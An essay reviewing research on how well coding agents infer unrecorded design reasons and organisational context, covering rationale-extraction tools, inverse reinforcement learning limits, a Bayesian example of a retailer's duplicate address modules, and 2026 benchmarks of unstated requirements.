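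The study also excluded chat and meetings because the projects had no consistent public record of them, so some of the missing reasons may have been given there. It is unclear whether companies record more or less than these projects. Volunteers who rarely meet have to write more down, while a company can require a ticket for every change, but its developers can also settle the matter in person.

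### Asking a model to find the reasons

Sun and colleagues spent about 83 hours labelling and summarising the recorded rationale for their 63 commits by hand, then built a tool called Argus to automate the work. Argus collects the artifacts linked to a commit and uses a language model to label the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, and then to summarise them. They developed the prompts on 13 of the commits and tested the tool on the other 50, using GPT-o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

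Argus found 164 of the 176 labels that the human annotators had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. But it also assigned 155 labels that they had not, so its precision was only 51.4%.

| Kind of rationale | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Need | 91.1% | 39.2% |
| Alternatives | 80.0% | 15.4% |
| All three | 93.2% | 51.4% |

Argus was least precise at identifying alternatives, the kind of rationale that people record least often. In one OkHttp issue, it labelled a commenter's suggested workaround as an alternative to the eventual change, even though another comment had pointed out that the application already contained that workaround. Such mistakes carried over into the summaries. Of the 14 commits in which Argus or the annotators had found alternatives, Argus had made them up in nine. An agent that relied on these summaries might avoid a good design because a summary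 wrongly implied that somebody had rejected it.

Two newer models did worse with the same prompt. GPT-5.2 had the same recall but a precision of only 42.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's precision was 29.4%. With prompts adapted to each model, precision rose to 52.4% and 32.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that don't state them. This counts as an error when the task is to find what people wrote, though a guess can still be useful if the agent labels it as one. All three models are well behind the best models of December 2026, which may be better at distinguishing stated reasons from guesses.

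The high recall is the share of recorded sentences that the tool found, not the share of all the reasons people had. Even a perfect tool would find a stated need for only 34 of the 63 commits, because the others don't record one.

Twelve Java programmers rated whether the summaries helped them understand the reasons for a change, and 29 of their 35 ratings were favourable. However, they were unfamiliar with the code, so they could not always tell whether a reason was true. Three of them asked for links to the original sources. Such links would let an agent distinguish a developer's own words from the model's interpretation.

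*Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (Karan, Dhar and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models can identify design decisions when given only the commit. The researchers selected 30 clearly written decisions from the tickets of three Apache projects. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 the message and changed lines of each matching commit and asked each model to write down the decision.

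Every model scored above 0.81 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. But one of the researchers read all 60 of Gemini's answers, half of them produced with examples in the prompt, and found that many described what had changed but not why. In one case, Hadoop's developers had moved a calculation out of a frequently used part of the program because it was causing a locking problem there. Gemini listed the classes involved but did not mention the locking problem. In another, it described three technical changes to a database's log without saying that they were meant to make the log faster.

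Adding examples of well-written decisions made the answers shorter but didn't help with the missing reasons. Karan and colleagues conclude that the limitation comes from the commits and will probably persist as models improve. A better model might well guess that the changes to the log were about speed, but only because that is a common reason for such changes. Shaw reports a similar pattern at a 2026 conference on software architecture, where several papers used AI to recover a system's structure from its code. The AI mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to them.

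The sample was small, only one person read the answers, and that person read only Gemini's. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the tickets in training. The reasons were often easy to find, because the researchers took the decisions from tickets whose numbers appear in the commit messages, and an agent with access to the tracker could have opened them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the second case, in which knowledge is recorded elsewhere, than about knowledge that nobody wrote down.

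### How teams that build agents respond

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked on software engineering agents at 12 organisations. They then surveyed 80 other builders of these agents. The interviewees said that much of the project knowledge an agent needs had never been written down, including the reasons for designs, historical constraints and local conventions. One described it as knowledge "passed down by word of mouth". Better search doesn't help an agent find this knowledge, because it isn't in any document.

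The survey respondents broadly agreed with the challenges that the interviews had identified, of which unwritten knowledge was one. They also rated three ways of responding to it:

- 83.8% thought it effective to turn recurring knowledge into reusable instructions for the agent, such as lists of known pitfalls and past constraints;
- 83.5% thought it effective to have the agent pause and pass unresolved gaps to a human, who can find the person who knows;
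- 73.1% thought it effective to give the agent context gradually, as the task requires it.

These figures are opinions from people who build agents, and nobody measured whether the practices improved the agents' designs. Three-quarters of the interviewees worked at large technology companies. But the first two responses make sense only if somebody can state the missing knowledge, which supports the view that much of it could be written down but hasn't been. The third helps an agent use what is already in writing. One interviewee kept instructions short because too much material could confuse the agent.

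People do write down a good deal once they have a reader who needs it. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) studied 91 files of rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent by July 2025. The rules told the agent how to run the tests, which existing helper functions to check before writing new ones, and when a file's own style should override the general guide. A new colleague might have learned much of this from review comments.

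The researchers sorted the rules into 15 kinds of desired behaviour. None is specifically about who controls a piece of code or what the business plans to do next. The engineers may have thought these facts were irrelevant to an agent or not theirs to disclose, or they may not have thought of them at all.

### How much better records could help

Better records could close most of the gap when the missing information is an ordinary technical reason. In the sample from Sun and colleagues, an agent that read only commit messages would learn why 10 of the 63 changes were needed. Following the links to issues, pull requests and comments would raise this to 34 without any new documentation. The developers who made the other 29 changes could probably have explained most of them in a sentence at the time, though fewer could do so years later.

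Suppose a sentence giving the reason for a change takes two minutes to write, and someone who lacks it later spends an hour working the reason out. Writing these sentences saves time overall if someone later needs the reason for more than one change in 30. Coding agents make this more likely, because they can check the history of every line they edit, which people rarely do. Rejected alternatives and constraints take longer to explain, so it makes more sense to record them for large or surprising changes than for every bug fix.

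Records also go out of date. A note that two modules are separate because of a planned sale becomes misleading when the sale falls through, and an agent may follow it for years. Somebody has to remember to correct it, which adds to the work of keeping records.

Records would help less with facts about the organisation. Nobody has counted how many of these facts are missing from the record, but some are secret, and others seem too obvious to mention. An engineer fixing a postcode bug has no reason to explain the company's reporting lines in the ticket. Writing down everything that might matter to a future change would be endless, and an agent would struggle to find the relevant line. It is often more efficient for the agent to ask someone while working on the change, because by then it knows which fact it needs.

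Records would help least with tacit judgement. An agent may learn from examples of good and bad changes that a team collects, but Naur's group B had plenty of documentation and still missed the simple solution.

A company can sometimes protect a design without recording the reason for it. The retailer could add a comment to both address modules that nobody should merge them without asking the head of billing. The comment would reveal nothing about the sale but would stop an agent from merging the modules to fix a postcode. It would give the agent no guidance on a later ticket for a third module that both departments could use.

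## Why the same code can have different reasons behind it

If nobody has left such a comment, an agent has to infer from other traces why the retailer has two address modules. A better model will learn more from those traces, but there is an argument that it could never learn everything it needs from them:

1. The best design depends partly on organisational context.
2. The agent sees only traces.
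3. Different contexts can leave the same traces.
4. Those contexts can call for different designs.

Therefore, traces alone do not always settle which design is best.

The conclusion follows if at least one pair of contexts looks the same to the agent but needs different designs. The argument would matter little if such pairs were very rare. Duplicate code is a good place to look for them because companies have it for many different reasons.

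### Reasons for duplicate code

Programmers call a duplicated piece of code a clone. *The Vision of Software Clone Management* (2020) lists several ways clones arise. A developer with a deadline may copy a solution that already works. Two developers may write the same logic independently. A team may also copy code expecting the two versions to diverge, a practice called forking.

Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, add business reasons for copying code. Financial institutions often do it so that a change to one system cannot break another, because an error can cost them far more than the extra maintenance. Kapser and Godfrey advise managers to find out why code was copied before deciding what to do about it. They judged that as many as 71% of the clones (copied sections of code) in the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet could be good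 for maintainability.

Godfrey and Kapser worked out most of the reasons for cloning from the code itself, which they call a subjective assessment. This is sometimes easy. When Linux programmers copied a driver to adapt it to another device, they named the original file in the copy, so the similarity was clearly not a coincidence. But in *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021), they recommend studying how developers think about cloning rather than only the code.

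*Governing the Commons* (Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2024) examined 31,007 file changes that ten teams at one company made over 35 months, and built a statistical model of how many code clones each team introduced in each of eight repositories. The teams behaved differently in different repositories, but the model couldn't explain why. The researchers then showed the results to some of the teams, who suggested plausible reasons why certain teams stood out. Those reasons may not all be right, but none of them were in the change history.

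### Three explanations for the address modules

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to separate what the agent can learn about the retailer from what it can't. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose the agent considers three explanations for the two modules and gives each a prior, its probability before the agent sees the evidence. The duplication may be an accident that nobody cleaned up (0.70), two teams may keep the modules apart with no sale planned (0.25), or the company may keep them apart because it plans to sell the shipping division (0.05).

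The agent then finds that the code is duplicated and that a file in the repository lists a different owner for each copy. The chance of finding this would be 0.2 if the duplication were an accident and 0.8 if either of the other explanations were true. Those two have the same chance because a secret plan wouldn't change the list of owners. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, then divides by the sum of these products.

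| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this trace | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Two teams, no planned sale | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Planned sale | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.38 | 1.00 (before rounding) |

The trace is useful because it makes deliberate separation more likely than an accident. But "two teams" is still five times as likely as "planned sale", as it was before the agent looked. The difference matters for the design because, using the earlier figures for the retailer, merging the modules would save 20 hours if there were no sale and lose 180 hours if there were one.

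More evidence of the same kind doesn't help with this. The agent might find that the two modules have never shared a reviewer, and then that they have separate release schedules. If each new trace has the same chances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the traces are otherwise independent, the probabilities change as follows.

| Traces of this kind | Accident | Two teams, no planned sale | Planned sale |
|---|---|---|---|
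| None | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 53% | 11% |
| Two | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Three | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 83% | 17% |

The agent's estimate of the probability of a sale more than triples, but only because the agent has ruled out an accident. The estimate cannot exceed one in six, even if the board has already signed the contract.

Statisticians have studied this problem in general. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) describes cases in which no data can change the relative odds of two models. In one example, a survey took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. There were 699 negative results, 52 positive and 36 missing. The share of infected people in the sample could be anything from 6.6%, if none of the missing results was positive, to 11.2%, if all of them were. Testing more people wouldn't narrow this range if results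 kept going missing at the same rate. A researcher can assume that the missing results resemble the others, but can't confirm this from the data.

An agent can always estimate the chance of a sale by starting from a prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) repeats a warning that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some unknowns the data add nothing to the prior. If the agent read thousands of files and then reported a 17% chance of a sale, the split between "two teams" and "planned sale" would still come entirely from its initial guess, even though the number would look like a finding.

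A different kind of trace can change the ratio. Suppose the agent also finds a ticket to move shipping's data to a separate database, and that the chance of such a ticket is 0.6 if the company plans a sale and 0.05 otherwise. Together with the list of owners, this ticket raises the probability of a sale to 0.59. A board that wants to keep a sale secret will therefore try to delay such tickets, since secrecy largely depends on making the company's records look as they would if there were no sale.

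### What an arranged room reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies it to a robot that starts work in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. Most ways of crossing the room carelessly would have broken it, so she probably cares about it. The robot works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its current state under each set of preferences she might have, and goes around the vase.

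Developers arrange a repository in much the same way. If the retailer's developers have spent years removing other duplicates but left these two modules alone, somebody probably wants both.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms and found cases where it fails. In one, the room looks the same whether or not Alice minds walking on the carpet, so it reveals little about whether she does. In another, a battery has disappeared and a toy train is running. Alice may want the train to run or may dislike having batteries around, and the method can barely distinguish the two. In a third, the vase is far from any route Alice would take. It would be intact whatever she thought of it, so the robot infers almost no preference and breaks it.

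The distant vase is probably the most relevant case for software. If nobody has ever come close to merging the address modules, we can't infer much from their separation about whether anyone would object. An agent that works faster than people, and restructures code they never had time to touch, will encounter more cases like this.

The original method also requires the robot to know in advance how its surroundings work, such as what breaks a vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces some of this knowledge with a learned model that works backwards from the current state to what people must have done. The newer method can sometimes learn a skill from a single observed state, but the paper concludes that information inferred this way cannot completely replace direct guidance about goals.

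### Goals and mistakes

The inference about the vase assumes that Alice is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

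The retailer's two modules could belong to a competent company that wants them separate, or to a careless one that wants a single module but has never got round to merging them. They could even belong to a company that consistently decides against its own goals, and so wants the opposite of everything it appears to want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. A short extra instruction can reverse both the goal and the planner, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation in which the person has no goals and just happens to act this way is among the simplest. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, although Armstrong and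 Mindermann argue for this without proving it. More observation wouldn't help, because their result already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent would need similar assumptions to decide whether duplicate code is deliberate or an oversight.

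Somebody's reasons remain ambiguous even when the observer knows how well they plan. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have several reasons for the same action. They think nobody will realistically remove all of this ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains, but they cite work that reduced it by observing behaviour in several environments.

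*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a result showing that an observer who already knows a competent agent's goal can infer its model of the world from its behaviour. Without further assumptions, though, the observer cannot infer both the goal and the model. If a coding agent knew that the retailer always chose the design cheapest to maintain, it could conclude from the two modules that the retailer expected to need them separate. But the coding agent usually knows neither the retailer's goals nor its expectations.

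An agent that only has to copy existing practice often doesn't need to know the reason for it. Not knowing becomes a problem when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an observer watches a medical AI choose between two treatments and tries to infer what the AI believes about a disease. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they make different predictions for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

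| Chance of a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

Treatment B is better for current patients whichever model the AI uses, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will prefer for patients on the second drug, no matter how many current patients the AI has treated. The retailer's modules raise a similar problem. "Two teams" and "planned sale" both explain why the modules have stayed apart so far, and the difference only matters when somebody proposes to merge them.

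### From one person to a company

This research concerns a single person or machine, and these papers don't test whether it applies to companies. Alice has one set of preferences, but the retailer's directors want different things. The retailer's code may be a compromise that nobody wanted, or may depend on who happened to attend a meeting. The backers of the London Stock Exchange's Taurus system never agreed on whom it should serve, so there was no shared goal for an observer to infer.

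This makes inference harder, because the same code has more possible explanations. But companies also produce more evidence than Alice does. Their employees have to explain decisions to each other to act together, and some of those explanations end up in tickets and reviews, so it is unclear whether a company is harder to understand than a person overall. The Bayesian calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires two explanations that make the available traces equally likely.

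### What a model already knows

Language models are trained on text about many companies, including how they reorganise, why they sell divisions and which duplicated code their developers regret. A model has probably learned many of the assumptions that people use to judge each other, and it can rule out a company that always acts against its own goals. So Armstrong and Mindermann's most extreme cases are not a serious obstacle to a coding agent in practice.

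This knowledge improves the agent's priors. If companies like the retailer rarely sell a division, the agent might lower its prior for a sale from 0.05 to 0.01. "Two teams" would then be 25 times as likely as "planned sale", and more traces of the same kind wouldn't change that ratio either. The new prior would give better answers across many companies but a worse one at the company that is about to sell, and the agent can't use general knowledge to work out whether it is working for that company.

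Skalse and Abate cite an experiment in which mistaken assumptions about how people behave led to large errors in the inferred goals, and more accurate assumptions reduced those errors. An agent that has read mostly about open-source projects might similarly be too quick to treat duplicate code as an accident.

A stronger objection is that the agent often doesn't need to know which explanation is true. If the postcode bug comes from storing postcodes as numbers, which drops any leading zero, then storing them as text is the right fix whether the duplication is an accident, a boundary between teams or preparation for a sale. Bellot and colleagues argue similarly that, in prediction, an observer can sometimes rule out a choice without knowing which model is correct, because another choice is better under every model that fits the evidence.

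Much everyday programming probably depends little on organisational context, because clear names, good tests and correct calculations suit almost any organisation. The best design depends on context mainly when the agent has to decide what to merge or split, who should control shared data, or which future changes should be easy. Those decisions may be a small share of an agent's tasks, but they are often hard to reverse.

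### Newcomers and full access

An engineer on their first day at the retailer sees the same two modules and knows no more about the directors than an agent does. If the argument showed that agents can't design software for an organisation, it would seem to show that new employees can't either, yet many of them go on to do it well.

New employees usually learn the reasons behind code by attending meetings, asking colleagues and remembering what they hear, rather than by inferring more from the same code. This gives them evidence that distinguishes one explanation from another. After six months, an engineer might have noticed that billing and shipping never appear in the same planning meeting, and heard a colleague explain why. An agent that starts each task with only the repository and a few notes misses most of this. This limitation comes from how companies use agents today, and they could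 give an agent more memory and more people to ask.

Newcomers also know that they are new, whereas *PRAXIS* claims that agents don't recognise when they lack undocumented knowledge. Its system therefore supplies relevant knowledge automatically whenever the agent touches the code concerned. The evidence for this general claim comes from particular failures in the paper's experiments, so it may not apply to every model. An agent with well-calibrated probabilities would at least notice that it had no evidence for choosing between "two teams" and "planned sale".

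Another objection is that the agent could read everything. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool that aims to reconstruct a project's context from fragments of notes and conversations, but needs access to all the internal discussions. With that access, an agent could distinguish many cases that look the same in the code. If two directors had emailed each other about the sale, the agent would be almost certain of it.

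Even then, the agent would miss what people decide in unrecorded conversations and what the company hasn't decided yet. If the board will vote on the sale in March, reading its January emails could improve the agent's estimate of the outcome but couldn't make it certain. Shaw adds that some of a client's values may be so deeply embedded in their culture that the client isn't aware of them. A company keeping a sale secret is also unlikely to give an agent full access.

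### What survives the objections

The argument holds for a fact when the best design depends on it, the available traces are about equally likely whether or not it is true, and nobody has told the agent. The retailer's reporting lines meet these conditions only until the agent asks a colleague or reads an organisation chart, whereas the secret sale meets them for much longer because almost everyone at the company is also unaware of it.

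This limits what anyone, not just a coding agent, can learn about certain facts from a given set of traces. A stronger model would face fewer such cases because it would be better at noticing small differences between traces, such as an unusual database ticket. Where the traces don't differ, it would have to rely on its prior, as would an engineer who had worked there for ten years but hadn't heard about the sale.

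## How well agents recover unstated requirements in tests

The traces do differ in many cases, and an agent that reads them well can learn what a project requires without being told. Researchers spent much of 2026 testing how well agents do this. Most of their tests take a task from a real project, withhold something its developers knew or later agreed on, and check whether the agent's change is consistent with it.

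### Passing tests and respecting the design

Code reviews are a good source for such tests because reviewers often reject a change that works and explain what else the project requires. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reviews from six open-source projects to build SWE-Shield, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) from April 2026. It has 495 issues and 1,787 design constraints, which are requirements a solution must meet beyond making the software work.

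To find the constraints, a language model went through review discussions six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion and the reason for it. It then compared the code before and after the review to check whether the developer had adopted the suggestion. Finally, it merged similar suggestions into 10,885 constraints, each with a problem, one or more ways to handle it, and the conditions under which each way applies. The researchers found 2,458 apparent matches between a constraint and an issue. Annotators checked them all and kept 1,787.

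Some of these constraints come from the review of the change that resolved the issue. An agent starts from the code before that review, so it can't look up the discussion. It has to infer the constraint from the code, the earlier history or general knowledge.

Three language models then voted on whether each patch (a proposed set of edits) satisfied each constraint, violated it or fell outside it. Their verdicts agreed with those of human experts 80.8% of the time on a sample of 318 patches. All the agents ran on models from 2025. The first four in the table worked on a harder set of issues than the last three.

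| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Passed the tests and met all applicable constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.44% | 4.74% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.18% | 7.51% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.43% | 13.83% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.69% | 22.53% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.25% | 25.62% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.75% | 30.00% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.95% | 34.57% |

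Of all patches, including those that failed the tests, between 32.64% and 50.20% met all applicable constraints. These figures slightly understate the agents' performance, because they count patches with no applicable constraints (12.65% to 24.17% of the total) as not meeting them. Among patches with at least one applicable constraint, the share that met them all ranged from about 43% to 57%.

Passing the tests had almost no association with meeting the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The highest value for any agent was 0.1157. Mistakes by the judges would make a real association look weaker, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

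An issue in Django, a web framework, shows how a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong for the project. Some database queries returned duplicates, so a developer added a call to distinct() to remove them, and the tests passed. Developers later reverted the change because it didn't handle duplicates correctly with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that used Exists(). Gemini 3 Pro, working on the same issue, used distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark.

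The failed attempt and its reversal were probably in Django's change history by then, so a more thorough agent might have found them. The reason for preferring Exists() is also technical and would still hold if another organisation took over Django, so it isn't organisational context in the strict sense.

The four models that ran in SWE-agent violated 377 different constraints between them, but only 35 of these were violated by all four. For each of the other 342, at least one model avoided a violation, which suggests that 2025 models could satisfy many of them. In some cases, though, that model's patch may not have touched the relevant code.

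### Requirements missing from the request

A failed test doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the task or wrote bad code. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *SWE-RPG*, using 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. They first asked ten experienced engineers what information developers need before starting work and which omissions cause the most mistakes. They used the answers to define six categories of requirement that people tend to leave out. GPT-5.4 then compared each original request with the developers' eventual change and listed what the request had left out. Two of the researchers reviewed every item.

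In one task, the request is a complaint that OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, strips spaces from the ends of values when it imports tab-separated files. The unstated requirement is to keep the import of comma-separated files unchanged. Tasks have an average of 4.53 unstated requirements.

| Category | Average number per task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent, including the scope of the change | 1.21 | 27% |
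| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | 22% |
| Technical context | 0.72 | 16% |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | 13% |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | 12% |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | 10% |

Only 13% concern business meaning, and even these are probably closer to domain knowledge than to a company's plans. No category covers who controls the code or who has to agree to a change.

In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each paired with six models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. The agents resolved 31.5% of tasks on average, and the best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong, based on the record of the agent's work. Missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending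 on the pairing, and were the most common cause of failure for most pairings. Poor planning accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and faulty code for 7.4% to 37.4%.

Choosing the earliest stage makes missed requirements look somewhat more important than they are. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the failure counts only under requirements, although the faulty code would have made the agent fail anyway. Some of the listed requirements may also be choices that one developer happened to make. OpenAI has raised a similar problem with benchmarks built from open-source work. The original issues were part of long exchanges between people, and developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other good solutions.

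The agents recovered the intent and scope of a request most reliably. Their coverage of points on code structure and naming was surprisingly low, at 42.0% for Codex and 54.2% for Claude Code, given that conventions are visible throughout a repository. These scores may understate what the agents inferred, because the judge looked for evidence in the record of the agent's work, and an agent can follow a naming convention without mentioning it.

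A request is even harder to interpret when it arrives in the middle of a long project. In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the message histories of 44 projects, which included documents and circuit boards as well as software. The histories averaged 181 messages. An agent received the history, the project files and the latest request, and had to make the change without breaking anything settled in earlier messages. Tests could check this for 37 requests from seven projects.

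In results from November 2026, six models delivered everything required in 11 of 222 attempts, or 4.95%. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 4 of its 37 attempts. The other models tested were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In a separate exercise, the models had to write down what each project required after the latest request. The history contained enough information to do this for 312 requests, and no model got any of them completely right. One wrong detail was enough to fail, but even when Wang, Fu and colleagues gave partial credit, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored only 0.17 out of 1.

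GPT-6 Astra selected 92% of the relevant messages on average, so finding them was not the main difficulty. However, only 23% of the messages it selected were relevant. The models also dropped requirements they had already identified. When a client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board, Opus 5.5 correctly listed the existing requirements, including eight mounting holes. It then omitted the whole mechanical layout from its updated list, although the client had not withdrawn any of it.

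### Telling the agent what it missed

Agents often violate constraints even after being told what they are. Yu and colleagues gave each agent the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise its first patch. The share of patches that violated at least one constraint fell from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 39.92% to 35.27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, an agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but its revised patch still sometimes fell back on its own version. Most of the models also passed fewer tests after revising.

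Some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judges. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking constraints with ordinary software tests. The constraints came from real reviews, and the researchers planted bugs in other projects where the same constraints made sense. In one task, a program silently accepts a data type it doesn't support. The repair has to raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. Each of the 303 tasks has one test for the repair and another for the constraint. The agents attempted every task both with and without a description of the constraint.

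| Model | Working repairs that met the constraint, without and with the description | All tasks with a working repair that met the constraint, without and with the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% and 70.5% | 41.3% and 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54.2% and 64.4% | 38.0% and 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7% and 64.2% | 36.3% and 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% and 46.4% | 3.3% and 4.3% |

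Without the description, GPT-5.5 met the constraint in about half of its working repairs, through good habits or luck. The description cut its violation rate from 45.4% to 29.5%, or by about a third. These figures are approximate because each model tried each task only once in each condition, and the repairs that worked were not always the same across conditions. The models did worst on constraints that required them to look beyond the immediate bug, for example by applying the fix more widely.

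The result was more extreme in the project-takeover experiment, where complete deliveries rose only from 11 to 18 out of 222 when Wang, Fu and colleagues supplied a correct list of what the project now required.

| Check | With the message history | With the correct requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 58.56% | 96.40% |
| Earlier requirements still hold | 51.35% | 90.99% |
| The requested change works | 6.31% | 9.01% |

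So the correct requirements mostly helped the agents avoid breaking what already worked. Wang, Fu and colleagues suggest that agents may keep their earlier assumptions or edit too little of the project. But the agents kept almost everything else working, so it is odd that they failed at the requested change nine times out of ten. The hidden tests may have required details that were not in the list. With only 37 requests, this experiment is weaker evidence than SWE-Gate about whether agents can use what they know.

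### Maintainers' verdicts and the newest models

An open-source project's maintainers know things about it that nobody has written down, so their judgement could in principle reveal what written constraints miss. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

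The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure allows for disagreement among reviewers, which was considerable. When METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Whether a project accepts a change therefore depends partly on who reviews it and when.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The main reasons for rejection were poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. The form had no category for conflicts with the project's plans, and because the issues were old, the maintainers had little reason to think about current plans.

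Newer models recover more unstated requirements than older ones, but they still miss many. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and marking criteria for their own projects. The criteria cover design as well as correctness. A submission earns points for each criterion it meets but gets zero if it fails any essential one, the same rule that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes for the previous version.

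Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, well ahead of Grok 4.7 at 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon at 26.3%. These are average scores, not shares of tasks completed. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, but the new tasks are larger and the criteria stricter, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that in its experience with Devin, models struggle to respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes.

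Most of these results come from open-source projects, which don't have to plan for the sale of a division. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to the retailer's situation because it uses private code licensed from companies. It has ten tasks, and each model attempts each task eight times. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%) and GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%), too close to say which model is better. In one task, the agent has to repair a billing service for many businesses, some of which set their own tax rate, while others get it from an outside provider or collect no tax. But the instructions for that task state the business rules openly.

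### Why unwritten context doesn't count

All of these tests can score only context that somebody has written down, because it would be unfair to mark an agent wrong for missing something it had no way to know. Cognition therefore scores unstated requirements that an agent "can be expected to infer", and Specific Labs requires any behaviour it tests to be "stated or reasonably discoverable".

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put this rule into mathematical form. Let A be the set of unstated behaviours that the author of a task intends, and R the part of A that a reader could infer from the request. The difference,

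A \ R,

contains everything in A that is not in R, which is the behaviour the author wants but the reader can't know about. Yao and colleagues treat a failure in this area as a defect in the request and don't count it against the agent.

Nobody can observe R directly, so the researchers estimate it from what the models do. They classify an unstated requirement as ambiguous, and excuse failures to meet it, if more than half of the models usually miss it. They acknowledge that this may also excuse failures to meet requirements that were clear but that most models ignored.

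Suppose a benchmark included the retailer's address modules, with an unstated requirement to keep them separate. If most models merged the two, this rule would treat the failure as a fault in the ticket and remove the requirement from the score. That is fair to the models, but it means that the less a company's files reveal about its plans, the less likely a benchmark is to measure whether agents respect them.

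Ordinary scores overstate how often agents meet even the requirements that do count. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 test-passing attempts from five benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement that the request stated or that most models had inferred.

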